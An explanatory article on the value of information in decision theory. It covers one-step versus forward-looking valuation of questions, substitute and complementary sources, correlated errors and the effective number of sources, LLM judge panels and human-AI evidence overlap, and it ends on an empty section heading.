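# The value of information when several sources can supply the same facts

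## How the value of a question is calculated

In decision theory, the value of information is how much an agent can expect its decision to improve if it sees a piece of information before it acts. The agent might be a doctor who could order one more test, or a software assistant that could interrupt its user with a question. Getting the information usually takes money, or at least somebody's time, and an agent that can quantify the benefit can weigh it against what it would spend.

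The calculation starts from what the agent does not know. Write θ for the true state of affairs and b(θ) for the probability that the agent gives to each possible state; the whole distribution b is the agent's belief. The agent also has a set of actions, and a payoff U(θ, a) for taking action a when the state is θ. If it has to act now, it can do no better than pick the action with the highest expected payoff, so acting now is worth

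V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a),

where the sum runs over the possible states. Suppose instead that the agent asks a question q first. Each possible answer y would move its belief from b to an updated belief b_y, by Bayes' rule, and the agent would then choose the best action for b_y. It cannot know beforehand which answer will come, but it can weight each V(b_y) by the probability p(y) of that answer. The value of the question is the gain over acting now:

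v(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b).

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this pair of formulas in *Value of Information* to decide when a language-model assistant should ask its user a question.

Suppose an agent must send either the short or the long version of a document, and thinks the user is equally likely to want either. The right version earns 100 and the wrong one earns 0, so sending one without asking has an expected value of 50. The agent can ask the user, whose answer is right 90% of the time whichever version is the right one. After either answer, the agent is 90% sure and sends the version the user named, which has an expected value of 90. The question is therefore worth 90 − 50 = 40.

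Counting cases gives the same figure. Suppose the agent would send the short version if it didn't ask. In 45% of cases the user wants the long version and says so, and the answer turns a failure into a success. In 5% of cases the user wants the short version but names the long one, and the answer does the reverse. The difference is 40% of 100, or 40. This figure is the answer's standalone value, written v(A) for a source A, because the agent will act on the answer at once and expects no other information, such as a file that might show which version the user wants.

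Asking also has a cost, here 20, in the same units as the payoff. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013, dating from 1991) defines the value of a piece of evidence as the most the decision maker would pay to see it, and its net value as that amount minus the cost. The net value of asking is 40 − 20 = 20, so the agent should ask. Subtracting the cost is valid only if adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises the value of the whole gamble to the decision maker by exactly that sum. This is true for an agent that cares only about its expected payoff.

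Perfect information, an answer that was always right, would raise the expected payoff from 50 to 100, so it would be worth 50. Real answers are imperfect, and no source or collection of sources about the user's wishes can be worth more than 50. An agent can therefore refuse any such answer priced at 55 without calculating its value.

### Why free information cannot hurt on average

Let p be the agent's probability that the user wants the long version. Acting now is worth 100 times the larger of p and 1 − p. The graph of this value against p is a V with its lowest point, 50, at p = 0.5. If the agent starts there, the user's answer is equally likely to move p to 0.9 or 0.1, and acting is worth 90 in either case. The value of the question is therefore 90 − 50 = 40, which is the height above the bottom of the V of a straight line between those two points.

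An agent's updated beliefs must average to the belief it started with, since an agent that expected to become more confident should be more confident already. For any fixed action, expected payoff is a straight-line function of the belief. V is the expected payoff of the best action, so it follows the highest of these lines at each belief. The highest of several straight lines is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives this proof in two lines and shows that a source which spreads the updated beliefs more widely around the same average cannot lower the expected payoff in any decision problem.

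The British statistician I. J. Good proved the result in 1967 without the geometry. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) goes through the steps. An agent that looks first can choose the best action for each thing it might see, while an agent that does not look has to choose a single action to cover every case. The agent that looks could still take that single action every time, so looking cannot leave it worse off in expectation. Mathematically, a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum. Looking brings no gain if the same action is best whatever the agent sees.

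Suppose the agent is already 95% sure that the user wants the long version. If the user says "long", its confidence rises to about 99%. If the user says "short", it falls to about 68%, so the long version is still more likely. Neither answer changes what the agent sends, so the question is worth nothing, even though the answer is as reliable as before. In general, an agent that assigns probability m to the likelier version gains 90 − 100m from asking if m is below 0.9, and nothing otherwise. At a cost of 20, asking is worthwhile only if the agent is less than 70% sure.

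Unequal stakes shift the probability at which the agent should change its action. Heckerman and colleagues give the threshold for acting on a hypothesis as C/(C + B), where B is the benefit of acting if the hypothesis is true and C is the loss from acting if it is false. If C is four times B, the agent should act only when the probability of the hypothesis is above 80%, and a test has no value to the agent if every possible result would leave that probability on the same side of 80%.

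Comparing two sources is harder, because which one is better may depend on the decision. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that one source is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem exactly when the other is a "garbling" of it, meaning the same signal with noise added by a process that has no further access to the truth. If a colleague passes on the user's answer and gets it wrong one time in ten, the relayed answer is right 82% of the time. It is worth 32 in the running example, and it is not worth more than the original for any decision. Most pairs of sources are not related in this way, so an agent has to calculate their values for the decision at hand.

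*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, lists the assumptions of Good's theorem: the agent maximises expected payoff, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, looking is free in every sense, and looking does not itself affect whether the action succeeds. The paper also describes a case in which looking is a bad idea. The hand of an unmarked clock can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance shows its position only to within one step either way. For 60 cents the viewer can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the hand's number is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. When the hand is at 53, a glance tells the viewer only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so the viewer buys the even ticket and loses. Wherever the hand points, a glance leads the viewer to buy the losing ticket.

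The case depends on a viewer who cannot tell exactly what the glance has revealed, and philosophers dispute whether perception works like that. An agent that reads a typed reply knows which reply it got, so it is more likely to fail by updating badly. If the agent that is 95% sure treats the user as infallible, it will follow every answer and earn 90 on average instead of 95, so the free answer leaves it worse off. The theorem also applies only to expected payoffs. Even with perfect updating, one answer in ten in the running example is wrong.

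### Information gain

Much work on choosing questions instead measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. An even choice between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, a certainty has 0, and a 90–10 split has 0.47. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy, which *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) writes as H(V) − H(V | A) for unknown variables V and observations A. In the running example, the information gain from the user's answer is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

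That formula leaves out payoffs, so a question can score well on it and be useless. Suppose the agent also does not know which of eight equally likely managers will read the document, and the choice of version does not depend on the reader. Asking for the manager's name yields 3 bits, more than five times as much as asking which version the user wants, but its decision value is zero.

Counting only uncertainty about things that affect the payoff helps, but the two measures still differ. The table shows this for the question about versions, with the agent starting at different levels of certainty.

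| Probability of the likelier version | Acting now | After the answer | Value | Value net of cost | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 90 | 40 | 20 | 0.53 |
| 70% | 70 | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 80 | 90 | 10 | −10 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 95 | 95 | 0 | −20 | 0.12 |

From the first row to the third, the value falls by three quarters, but the information gain falls by only a third. In the last row, the answer has no value, even though the agent still learns something from it about what it is deciding.

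The statistician Lindley proposed the entropy measure in 1956 for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. The measure also gives the right value in one decision problem, where an agent must announce a probability forecast and its payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happens. V(b) then equals minus the entropy of b, so the value of any question is its information gain. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) generalize this match in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, where a measure of information is valid if it equals the value of the news in some decision problem. An agent that ranks questions by entropy therefore acts as though it faced the forecaster's problem, which may differ from its own.

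### Where the formula came from, and why it looks one step ahead

The idea is older than Good's proof. Torsell traces versions of it to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer made it a practical method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Raiffa taught the method as a tree with four moves: choose an experiment, see its outcome, choose a final act, and learn the truth. Working backwards through the tree gives the formula above. Later work usually cites the 1961 book alongside Ronald Howard's paper "Information Value Theory" (1966).

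The four-move tree allows only one experiment, but a doctor or a diagnostic program can usually choose among many tests, picking each one after seeing the results of the last. To combine the results, builders of such programs often assumed conditional independence, meaning that once the true state is known, one result doesn't help predict another. Two people who each answer correctly 90% of the time are conditionally independent if their mistakes are unrelated. Their answers will still tend to agree, because both are usually right. Under this assumption, each answer multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, here 0.9/0.1 = 9, so two answers in favour of the long version take the agent from even odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the second person merely repeats the first, the correct multiplier for the second answer is 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

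Conditional independence makes updating easy, but planning which tests to run is still hard. Ten tests can be run in 3,628,800 orders, and a plan in which each choice depends on earlier results has many more branches. Krause and Guestrin (2014) proved in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that just computing the decision value of a set of observations is intractable in general (#P-complete), even when all the observations are conditionally independent given a single cause.

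Practitioners therefore used a shortcut called the one-step, or myopic, calculation. They valued each test as if the decision maker would act immediately after seeing its result, ran the test with the highest net value, and repeated the procedure until no test was worth its cost. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by G. A. Gorry in which the shortcut did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

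Language-model agents now use the same procedure. Dong and colleagues have the model assign a probability to each thing the user might want, simulate the possible replies to a closed question, re-estimate the probabilities after each simulated reply, and ask only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. In a guessing game that mixed animals worth 1 point with medical diagnoses worth 10, an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule cannot do worse on average than acting at once, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The most likely cause of the negative score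 is the model's probability estimates, which were less well calibrated for the diagnoses than for the animals.

The procedure values each question as if it were the last one before the agent acts. But it starts again after every answer, so the agent may ask ten questions in a row. Heckerman and colleagues had already noticed this inconsistency in 1991, and better estimates would not remove it.

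## Why the one-step calculation sets the wrong price

Suppose the job in the running example also requires the agent to open a file before it sends anything, and reading the file is free. In 60% of cases the file correctly states which version the user wants. In the other 40% it contains no information about this. Whether the file contains the information does not depend on which version the user wants or on whether the user's answer would be mistaken.

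With the file alone, the agent earns 100 when the file settles the matter and 50 on average when it has to guess, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. Adding the user's answer makes the cases that the file leaves open worth 90 instead of 50, which raises the expected payoff to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. The answer therefore adds 16, which is 24 less than its standalone value of 40, because the agent would have got that 24 from the file anyway.

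Asking still costs 20, so the agent's three possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Payoff before costs | Expected cost of asking | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first, then read the file | 96 | 20 | 76 |
| Read the file and never ask | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Read the file, and ask only if it is silent | 96 | 8 | 88 |

An agent that follows the one-step rule asks first, because 40 is more than 20. It pays 20 for an answer that is worth 16 to it, so it ends up with 76 on average, 4 less than it would have earned with nobody to ask.

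The figure of 16 is an average over two cases. The answer is worth nothing if the file settles the matter and 40 if it doesn't. An agent that must decide before reading the file should value the answer at 16 and decline to ask. An agent that can read the file first should do so, since it then pays for the question only 40% of the time. This saves 12 on average compared with asking first, which the agent would have to weigh against what it would lose by waiting if the file came late.

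The agent can avoid the mistake by luck if the file is one of the queries on its list. The one-step rule then compares a free file worth 30 with a question worth 20 net of cost, so the agent reads first. But if the file settles the matter only 30% of the time, its standalone value falls to 15. The agent then asks first and earns 73, when reading first would have earned 79.

Chopra (2025) states in *A Note on Complementary and Choice of Information* that the value of a signal today depends on everything the decision maker expects to learn before deciding. In one of the paper's cases, a doctor must choose a test while the result of an earlier one is still pending. A new test that would always agree with the pending one is worth nothing to the doctor, however accurate it is.

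The one-step calculation correctly accounts for information the agent already has. If the agent has read the file, the calculation correctly values the question at 0 or 40, depending on what the file contained. It also assigns zero value to asking a colleague who would only repeat what the user has just said. As long as the agent updates its belief correctly, the calculation leaves out only information still to come.

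### Substitutes and complements

The value that a source A adds for an agent that also has, or will have, a source B is its conditional value:

v(A | B) = v(A, B) − v(B).

In the file example, the two sources together are worth 96 − 50 = 46 and the file alone is worth 30, so the answer adds 16 to the file. Sources are substitutes if they are worth less together than the sum of their standalone values, and complements if they are worth more. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) points out that v(A | B) exceeds v(A) exactly when v(A, B) exceeds v(A) + v(B). The standalone price is therefore too high for substitutes and too low for complements.

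Having the answer reduces the file's value by 24, from 30 to 6, and having the file reduces the answer's value by the same amount. Substitution is most extreme when two sources are identical. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) gives the example of two signals that both reveal the result of a coin toss. Once you have either signal, the other adds nothing.

A file that may settle the matter also limits what any other source can be worth. Perfect information is worth 50 here, and the file already supplies 30 of that. Even an infallible answer is therefore worth at most 20 to an agent that will read the file, so the agent would gain nothing by buying it in advance for 20.

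Sources can be substitutes even if they don't share evidence or errors. Suppose two people can each tell the agent which version the user wants, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If they agree, the agent follows them. If they disagree, the two versions are equally likely again, and the agent has to guess. It chooses correctly in the 81% of cases where both people are right and in half of the 18% where they disagree, for a total of 90%. That is the same accuracy it gets from one person, so two answers are worth 40, the same as one.

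### When the standalone price is too low

Suppose an agent can act or do nothing. Acting gains 10 if conditions are good and loses 30 if they are bad, and doing nothing yields 0. Good and bad conditions are equally likely. The threshold formula of Heckerman and colleagues implies that the agent should act only if it is more than 30/(30 + 10) = 75% sure that conditions are good. The agent can consult two sources, each right 70% of the time, whose errors are unrelated.

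One favourable report raises the agent's confidence to 70%, which is too low for it to act. An unfavourable report gives it even less reason to. Each source alone is therefore worth nothing. But two favourable reports together raise the odds to (7/3)² = 49 to 9, or 84%, and the agent acts. Half the time conditions are good, and both reports are then favourable in 49% of cases. The other half of the time conditions are bad, and both are favourable in 9%. The pair is worth

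0.5 × 0.49 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.09 × 30 = 2.45 − 1.35 = 1.10.

At any positive price, an agent that follows the one-step rule buys neither report. A better plan is to buy one and to buy the other only if the first was favourable, which happens half the time. At a price of c per report, this plan earns 1.10 − 1.5c, so it is worth following at any price below about 0.73. After one favourable report the other is worth 2.20, so an agent following the one-step rule would buy it at these prices, but it never buys the first.

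A similar problem arises with the two people who each know the user's wishes. An agent that has heard one of them gains nothing from hearing the other, so it stops. But if a third equally reliable person is available, the agent can ask all three and follow the majority, which is right 97.2% of the time. The two further answers are together worth 7.2, even though neither is worth anything alone.

A purer case is XOR, or "exclusive or", where the truth depends on whether two facts match. Suppose the user replies "the same version as last time" or "the other one", and a log records which version went out last time. If the agent starts at even odds on both points, seeing only the reply or only the log leaves it at even odds about which version to send, but seeing both tells it which one. Each is worth 0 alone, and the pair is worth 50, as much as perfect information. Chen and Waggoner use the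 same structure as their basic example of complements.

Amin and colleagues give a medical version. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are unrelated. A flag from either one multiplies the odds by 70, but the disease is so rare that the patient still has only a 6.5% chance of having it. With flags from both, the chance is 83.1%. If treatment is justified only above 50%, neither can justify it alone, and a hospital that tested the AI system by itself would find that it improved no decisions. Used together, they would justify treating 49% of the patients who have the disease.

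The result depends on the errors being unrelated. Amin and colleagues contrast it with the case of an AI system that mainly summarises an X-ray an expert has already examined. The summary may be useful to a non-expert, but it adds almost nothing for the expert. In the rare-disease case, if the AI system reproduced the doctor's flags, two flags would leave the patient's chance of having the disease at 6.5%.

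They also prove that the ratio v(A | H)/v(A), where H is what the human knows and A is the AI system's output, can take any value from zero upwards. It is 0 for a duplicate and 0.4 for the user's answer in the file example (16/40). A high score on a standalone benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will be much help to somebody who already has information. Its score may improve because it has become better at things its users already know. The theorem proves that such cases exist but not how common they are, and many of the large ratios come from sources whose standalone value is close to zero.

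### Small amounts of information

A single source can also be worth nothing until it is reliable enough to change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent is 70% sure which version the user wants, and the user's answer may be wrong. An answer that is right between 50% and 70% of the time never gives the agent a reason to switch, so it is worth nothing. Each percentage point above 70 adds 1, so an answer that is right 80% of the time is worth 10, and one that is right 90% of the time is worth 20.

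Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that this shape is general, and that the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* explains that free information never has a negative value, so if the first small amount adds nothing and the whole is useful, returns must increase over some range. An agent that prices information one small piece at a time may therefore reject every piece, even though the full amount would be worth its cost.

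One exception is an agent at exactly even odds, who gains from the first percentage point of reliability above 50% because any news breaks the tie. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the source alone under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value, whatever the payoffs. Whitmeyer (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, showing that another natural way of measuring the quantity of information gives diminishing returns throughout. Whether a little information is worthless therefore depends partly on how information is measured. The practical warning still holds, because a real agent buys whole answers of a given reliability, and in the example an answer that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing.

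### The same sources in different decisions

*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) proposed a definition that would let an agent label two sources as substitutes regardless of the decision it faces. Two signals are substitutes if, in every decision problem, each becomes less valuable when the other is available, and complements if each always becomes more valuable.

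Chen and Waggoner object that most pairs of signals would then be neither substitutes nor complements. Temperature and dew point are complements to a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, because rain is likely when the two are close. They are more like substitutes when the commuter is deciding how warmly to dress, since either reading gives a fair idea of how the day will feel. The share prices of two technology companies are substitutes to an investor considering a fund that tracks the whole sector, but complements to one choosing between the two. Chen and Waggoner therefore define the terms for one fixed decision and one set of prior beliefs. They extend the definition to any number of signals using submodularity, the formal version of diminishing returns.

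The table below shows how changing only the loss from acting in bad conditions affects the example of the two 70% sources. The sources, their errors and the even odds stay the same.

| Loss in bad conditions | Confidence needed to act | One source alone | Both sources | One source, given the other | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | Substitutes |
| 15 | 60% | 1.25 | 1.78 | 0.53 | Substitutes |
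| 20 | 67% | 0.50 | 1.55 | 1.05 | Complements |
| 30 | 75% | 0.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | Complements |

With a loss of 10, one favourable report is enough for the agent to act, and a second source never improves on that. As the loss grows, a single report becomes a weaker reason to act and confirmation becomes more valuable. The sources change from substitutes to complements when the loss passes about 17.8.

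Chen and Waggoner use the same device to prove a theorem. They construct a decision in which the payoff from acting well is the same for every belief that an agent could reach with one signal, and rises only for the more extreme beliefs that need several signals. The signals then have value only in combination. This construction fails only if, at least some of the time, each signal alone leads to the belief that all of them would produce together. So signals that are substitutes for every decision have to be close to duplicates. Complements are less restricted. The two signals in the XOR case are complements in every decision, even if each is somewhat more likely to come out one way than the other.

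Measuring information by entropy hides this dependence on the decision. Chen and Waggoner show that signals with unrelated errors are always substitutes for the forecaster with the logarithmic payoff, for whom value equals information gain. Each of the 70% sources yields 0.12 bits, and the pair yields 0.22, slightly less than the sum. An agent that ranked queries by information gain would therefore conclude that the sources had diminishing returns, even when the loss is 30 and neither source is worth anything without the other.

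The logarithm matters here because signals with unrelated errors can be complements if the forecaster's score depends instead on the square of the error. In Chen and Waggoner's example, the forecaster is already 90% sure of an event and each signal is right 80% of the time. One signal is worth 0.030, and the two together are worth 0.068, more than twice as much, because it takes two contrary signals to seriously weaken such a strong starting belief.

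The value of information also depends on which actions are available. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, describes a doctor who can either put an injured hand in a cast or leave it alone. If a sprain and a fracture are equally likely, any information helps. But if the doctor can also prescribe gentle exercises, which are best when the diagnosis is uncertain, then news that barely shifts the doctor's belief is worth nothing, because exercises remain the best choice. With this third option, two weak signals that were each useful before could be useful only in combination.

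A single source can also contain both kinds of material. Suppose two colleagues both know which version the user wants, and each also holds one of two clues that answer a second question only when combined. The colleagues count as substitutes if the first question matters slightly more than the second, and as complements if it matters slightly less. Chen and Waggoner use a pair like this to show that a single label can mislead. An agent should value the parts separately here, because it needs only one colleague to answer the first question but both to answer the second.

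Chopra instead criticises the definition by Börgers and colleagues as too narrow, because it excludes some sources that plainly add to each other. For example, two tests that are never wrong about the same patient do not count as complements. Chopra compares a test with an equally accurate one whose errors are unrelated to those of the pending test. The +10 or −30 decision shows why this comparison is useful. If the agent expects one 70% report anyway, a second 70% source adds 0 if it always repeats the first, 1.10 if its errors are unrelated to the first's, and 2.00 if the two are never wrong at the same time. The second source's standalone value is 0 in all three cases.

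### Telling which way the price is wrong

An agent often can't calculate the joint value of two sources, but it may still be able to tell whether the standalone price of one is too high or too low. The price is too high if the other source will make this one's answer less likely to change what the agent does, and too low if it will make such a change more likely.

In the file example, an agent that would otherwise send the short version changes its choice in 50% of cases if it asks only the user. If it will also read the file, the user's answer can change its choice only when the file doesn't contain the answer, which happens in 20% of cases. Each change is worth 80 on average, so the value of asking falls from 40 to 16. With the two 70% sources and a loss of 30, one report alone never changes the action, but once the agent has the other report, it changes the action in 29% of cases.

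A source that could never change the action by itself cannot lower the price of another. Because free information cannot hurt on average, v(A, B) is at least v(A), and so

v(A) − v(A | B) = v(A) + v(B) − v(A, B) ≤ v(B).

B therefore reduces the value of A by at most B's standalone value. If B is worth nothing alone, A's standalone price can only be right or too low. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove this geometrically in *All Substitution Is Local*, and they also checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Their argument assumes that the agent updates correctly and chooses from a finite list of actions. If the agent can adjust the action finely, as with a dose, almost any news will change it a little, and few sources will pass the test of never changing the action.

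Two sources that can both change the action are not necessarily substitutes. In Shah and colleagues' example, the state is X, Y or Z. One action pays 12 in state X, 0 in Y and 3 in Z. Another pays 12 in state Y, 0 in X and 3 in Z. A cautious action pays 9 in state Z and 3 otherwise. An X-test is right three times in four about whether the state is X, and a Y-test is equally reliable about whether it is Y. The table gives the tests' values at three starting beliefs.

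| Probabilities of X, Y and Z | X-test alone | Y-test alone | Y-test, given the X-test | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, 18%, 73% | 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | Complements |
| 25%, 17%, 58% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.14 | Complements |
| 42%, 42%, 17% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.09 | Substitutes |

In the last row, both tests help the agent choose between the action suited to X and the one suited to Y, and the first test mostly settles that choice. In the middle row, the X-test can move the agent from the cautious action to the one suited to X, and the Y-test can move it to the one suited to Y. Each test rules out a different alternative, so the Y-test becomes more than twice as valuable once the agent has the X-test.

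In the first row, counting changed actions gives the wrong answer. The Y-test changes the action in 34% of cases without the X-test and only 24% with it, yet the Y-test is worth more when the agent also has the X-test. The X-test usually makes X less likely, leaving the agent to choose mainly between Y and Z. A result that points to Y is then a better reason to abandon the cautious action. The average gain from each change rises from 0.20 to 0.35, which more than makes up for the fewer changes. When the chance of a change and the average gain move in opposite directions, the agent has to multiply them to find the test's value.

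## Measuring how much sources overlap

To work out a conditional value, an agent must know how often its sources go wrong together. The usual measure is the correlation between their errors, written ρ. It is 0 if knowing one source's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if the errors always match.

Suppose n sources each report an unknown number. Their errors average zero, each has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The agent averages the reports. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it, which here means n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the average is

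[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m independent sources would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the effective number of independent sources approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, a thousand sources are no better than two independent ones. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ between sources, and the shared error, with variance ρσ², remains however many sources the agent consults. If errors tend to offset each other, ρ is negative and the effective number exceeds n. Two sources whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are as good as four independent ones.

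The survey statistician Leslie Kish used the same formula in 1965 for samples whose members resemble each other. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler applied it to advice in "Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources" (1985). They assumed normally distributed errors, asked how many independent sources a dependent set is equivalent to, and derived the ceiling of 1/ρ on that number.

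The effective number of sources measures accuracy, and the agent still has to convert that into value. Suppose it must estimate a number, and its loss is the square of its error. Its initial uncertainty has variance 1, so its expected loss is 1 if it acts at once. Precision is 1 divided by variance, and the precisions of independent, normally distributed sources add. If each source has precision 4, then m effective sources reduce the expected loss to 1/(1 + 4m).

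| Sources | Effective number, ρ = 0 | Value | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.889 | 1.33 | 0.842 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.952 | 1.67 | 0.870 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.976 | 1.82 | 0.879 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.000 | 2 | 0.889 |

With a correlation of 0.5, an agent that already has one source can gain at most 0.089 from all the others combined, which is as much as a single independent source would add.

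### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use several language models to grade another model's output, hoping that the graders' mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset according to whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model counted as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At the same average correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, and five judges would already provide about 2.

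The 2.18 comes from putting the correlation into the formula, so it can't be used to confirm that the formula is useful. The panel's accuracy is better evidence. Kohli calculated that a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time if the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently on items of similar difficulty. The real vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On two further sets of 1,000 items, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although nobody could have identified that judge without knowing the right answers.

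Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy and by estimates of its typical errors, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one.

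All these figures depend on what counts as an error. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the last, a judge that chooses either of the other two is wrong by Kohli's measure, although the two choices differ from human opinion in different ways. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, collected 96,000 judgments from 32 models, most of them newer than Kohli's, on the same three kinds of item. They compared the judgments with the full spread of the hundred human answers and found that the panel's effective size depended on how they made the comparison.

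| What the comparison measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the most common human answer | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Distance from the human percentages | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of the judges' deviations | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The figures for errors use the formula above. The figures for distance give the number of randomly chosen human answers per item that would match the human percentages as closely as the panel does. The figures for variety give the number of such answers whose deviations from those percentages would be as varied as the panel's. An agent that needs a single label should look at errors, and one that wants to know how divided people are should look at distance. Variety alone is a poor guide to accuracy, because judges can be wrong in many different ways and still be far off on average. Li and colleagues construct a four-judge panel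 in which variety rises by 14% while the squared distance from the human percentages rises by 25%.

Adding more judges of the same kind would achieve little. If the panel's averages stayed the same, 32 judges would provide at least 94% of the effective size, measured by distance, of an unlimited panel. Replacing judges helped more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and searched for the best panel they could make by replacing at most two. In all eight combinations of task and panel size, including a task on toxic comments, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and had 25% to 56% more variety. The models they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. The strong models made the same mistakes, so a weaker model that made different ones was more useful. But Li and colleagues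 tested the panels on the same items they had used to choose them, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

### The overlap coefficient

One source may contain all the information in another and more, but a correlation doesn't capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Amin and colleagues describe the asymmetry with a model in which a human and an AI system each average small, equally informative cues about an unknown quantity. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has. It equals the covariance of their errors divided by the variance of the human's error.

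The AI's report can then be split into a part that the human could have predicted and a new part whose error is unrelated to the human's. If τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the human and the AI, the precision of the new part is

τ_new = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H).

With an initial precision of τ₀, and a payoff that again depends on squared error, the AI's conditional value is

v(A | H) = 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) − 1/(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_new).

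Suppose the initial precision is 1 and the human and the AI each have a precision of 4. Alone, the AI reduces the expected loss from 1 to 1/5, so its standalone value is 0.80. If the human and the AI have no cues in common, adding the AI to the human reduces the expected loss from 1/5 to 1/9, so its added value is 0.089. Most of the fall from 0.80 therefore occurs even without shared evidence, because the human has already removed four fifths of the expected loss.

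If the human already has half of the AI's cues, the new part has precision 0.25/(0.25 − 0.0625) = 1.33, and the AI adds 1/5 − 1/6.33 = 0.042. These are the gains from the second source in the earlier table, because λ equals ρ when the two sources are equally precise.

The AI's summary adds a precision of only 1.33, less than half of its total of 4, because the human can't completely separate the new cues in it from the familiar ones. If the AI reported its new cues separately, they would have their full precision of 2 and would add 1/5 − 1/7 = 0.057. An adviser that points out what the listener doesn't already know can therefore be worth more than one that gives only its overall conclusion.

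The direction of the overlap matters when the sources are unequal. Suppose the AI has a precision of 8 and has seen every cue the human has. Half of the AI's cues are new to the human, so λ is 0.5 and the human should consult it. But the AI would learn nothing from consulting the human. An agent deciding whether to ask a person needs to know what share of the person's evidence it already has.

Amin and colleagues also argue that λ should stay roughly constant as AI systems improve, provided the systems keep drawing at random on the same pool of evidence. λ would change if a system gained access to a new sensor, or to records that only people used to see. They prove this within their model but do not measure λ in any real task.

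### Estimating conditional value from past decisions

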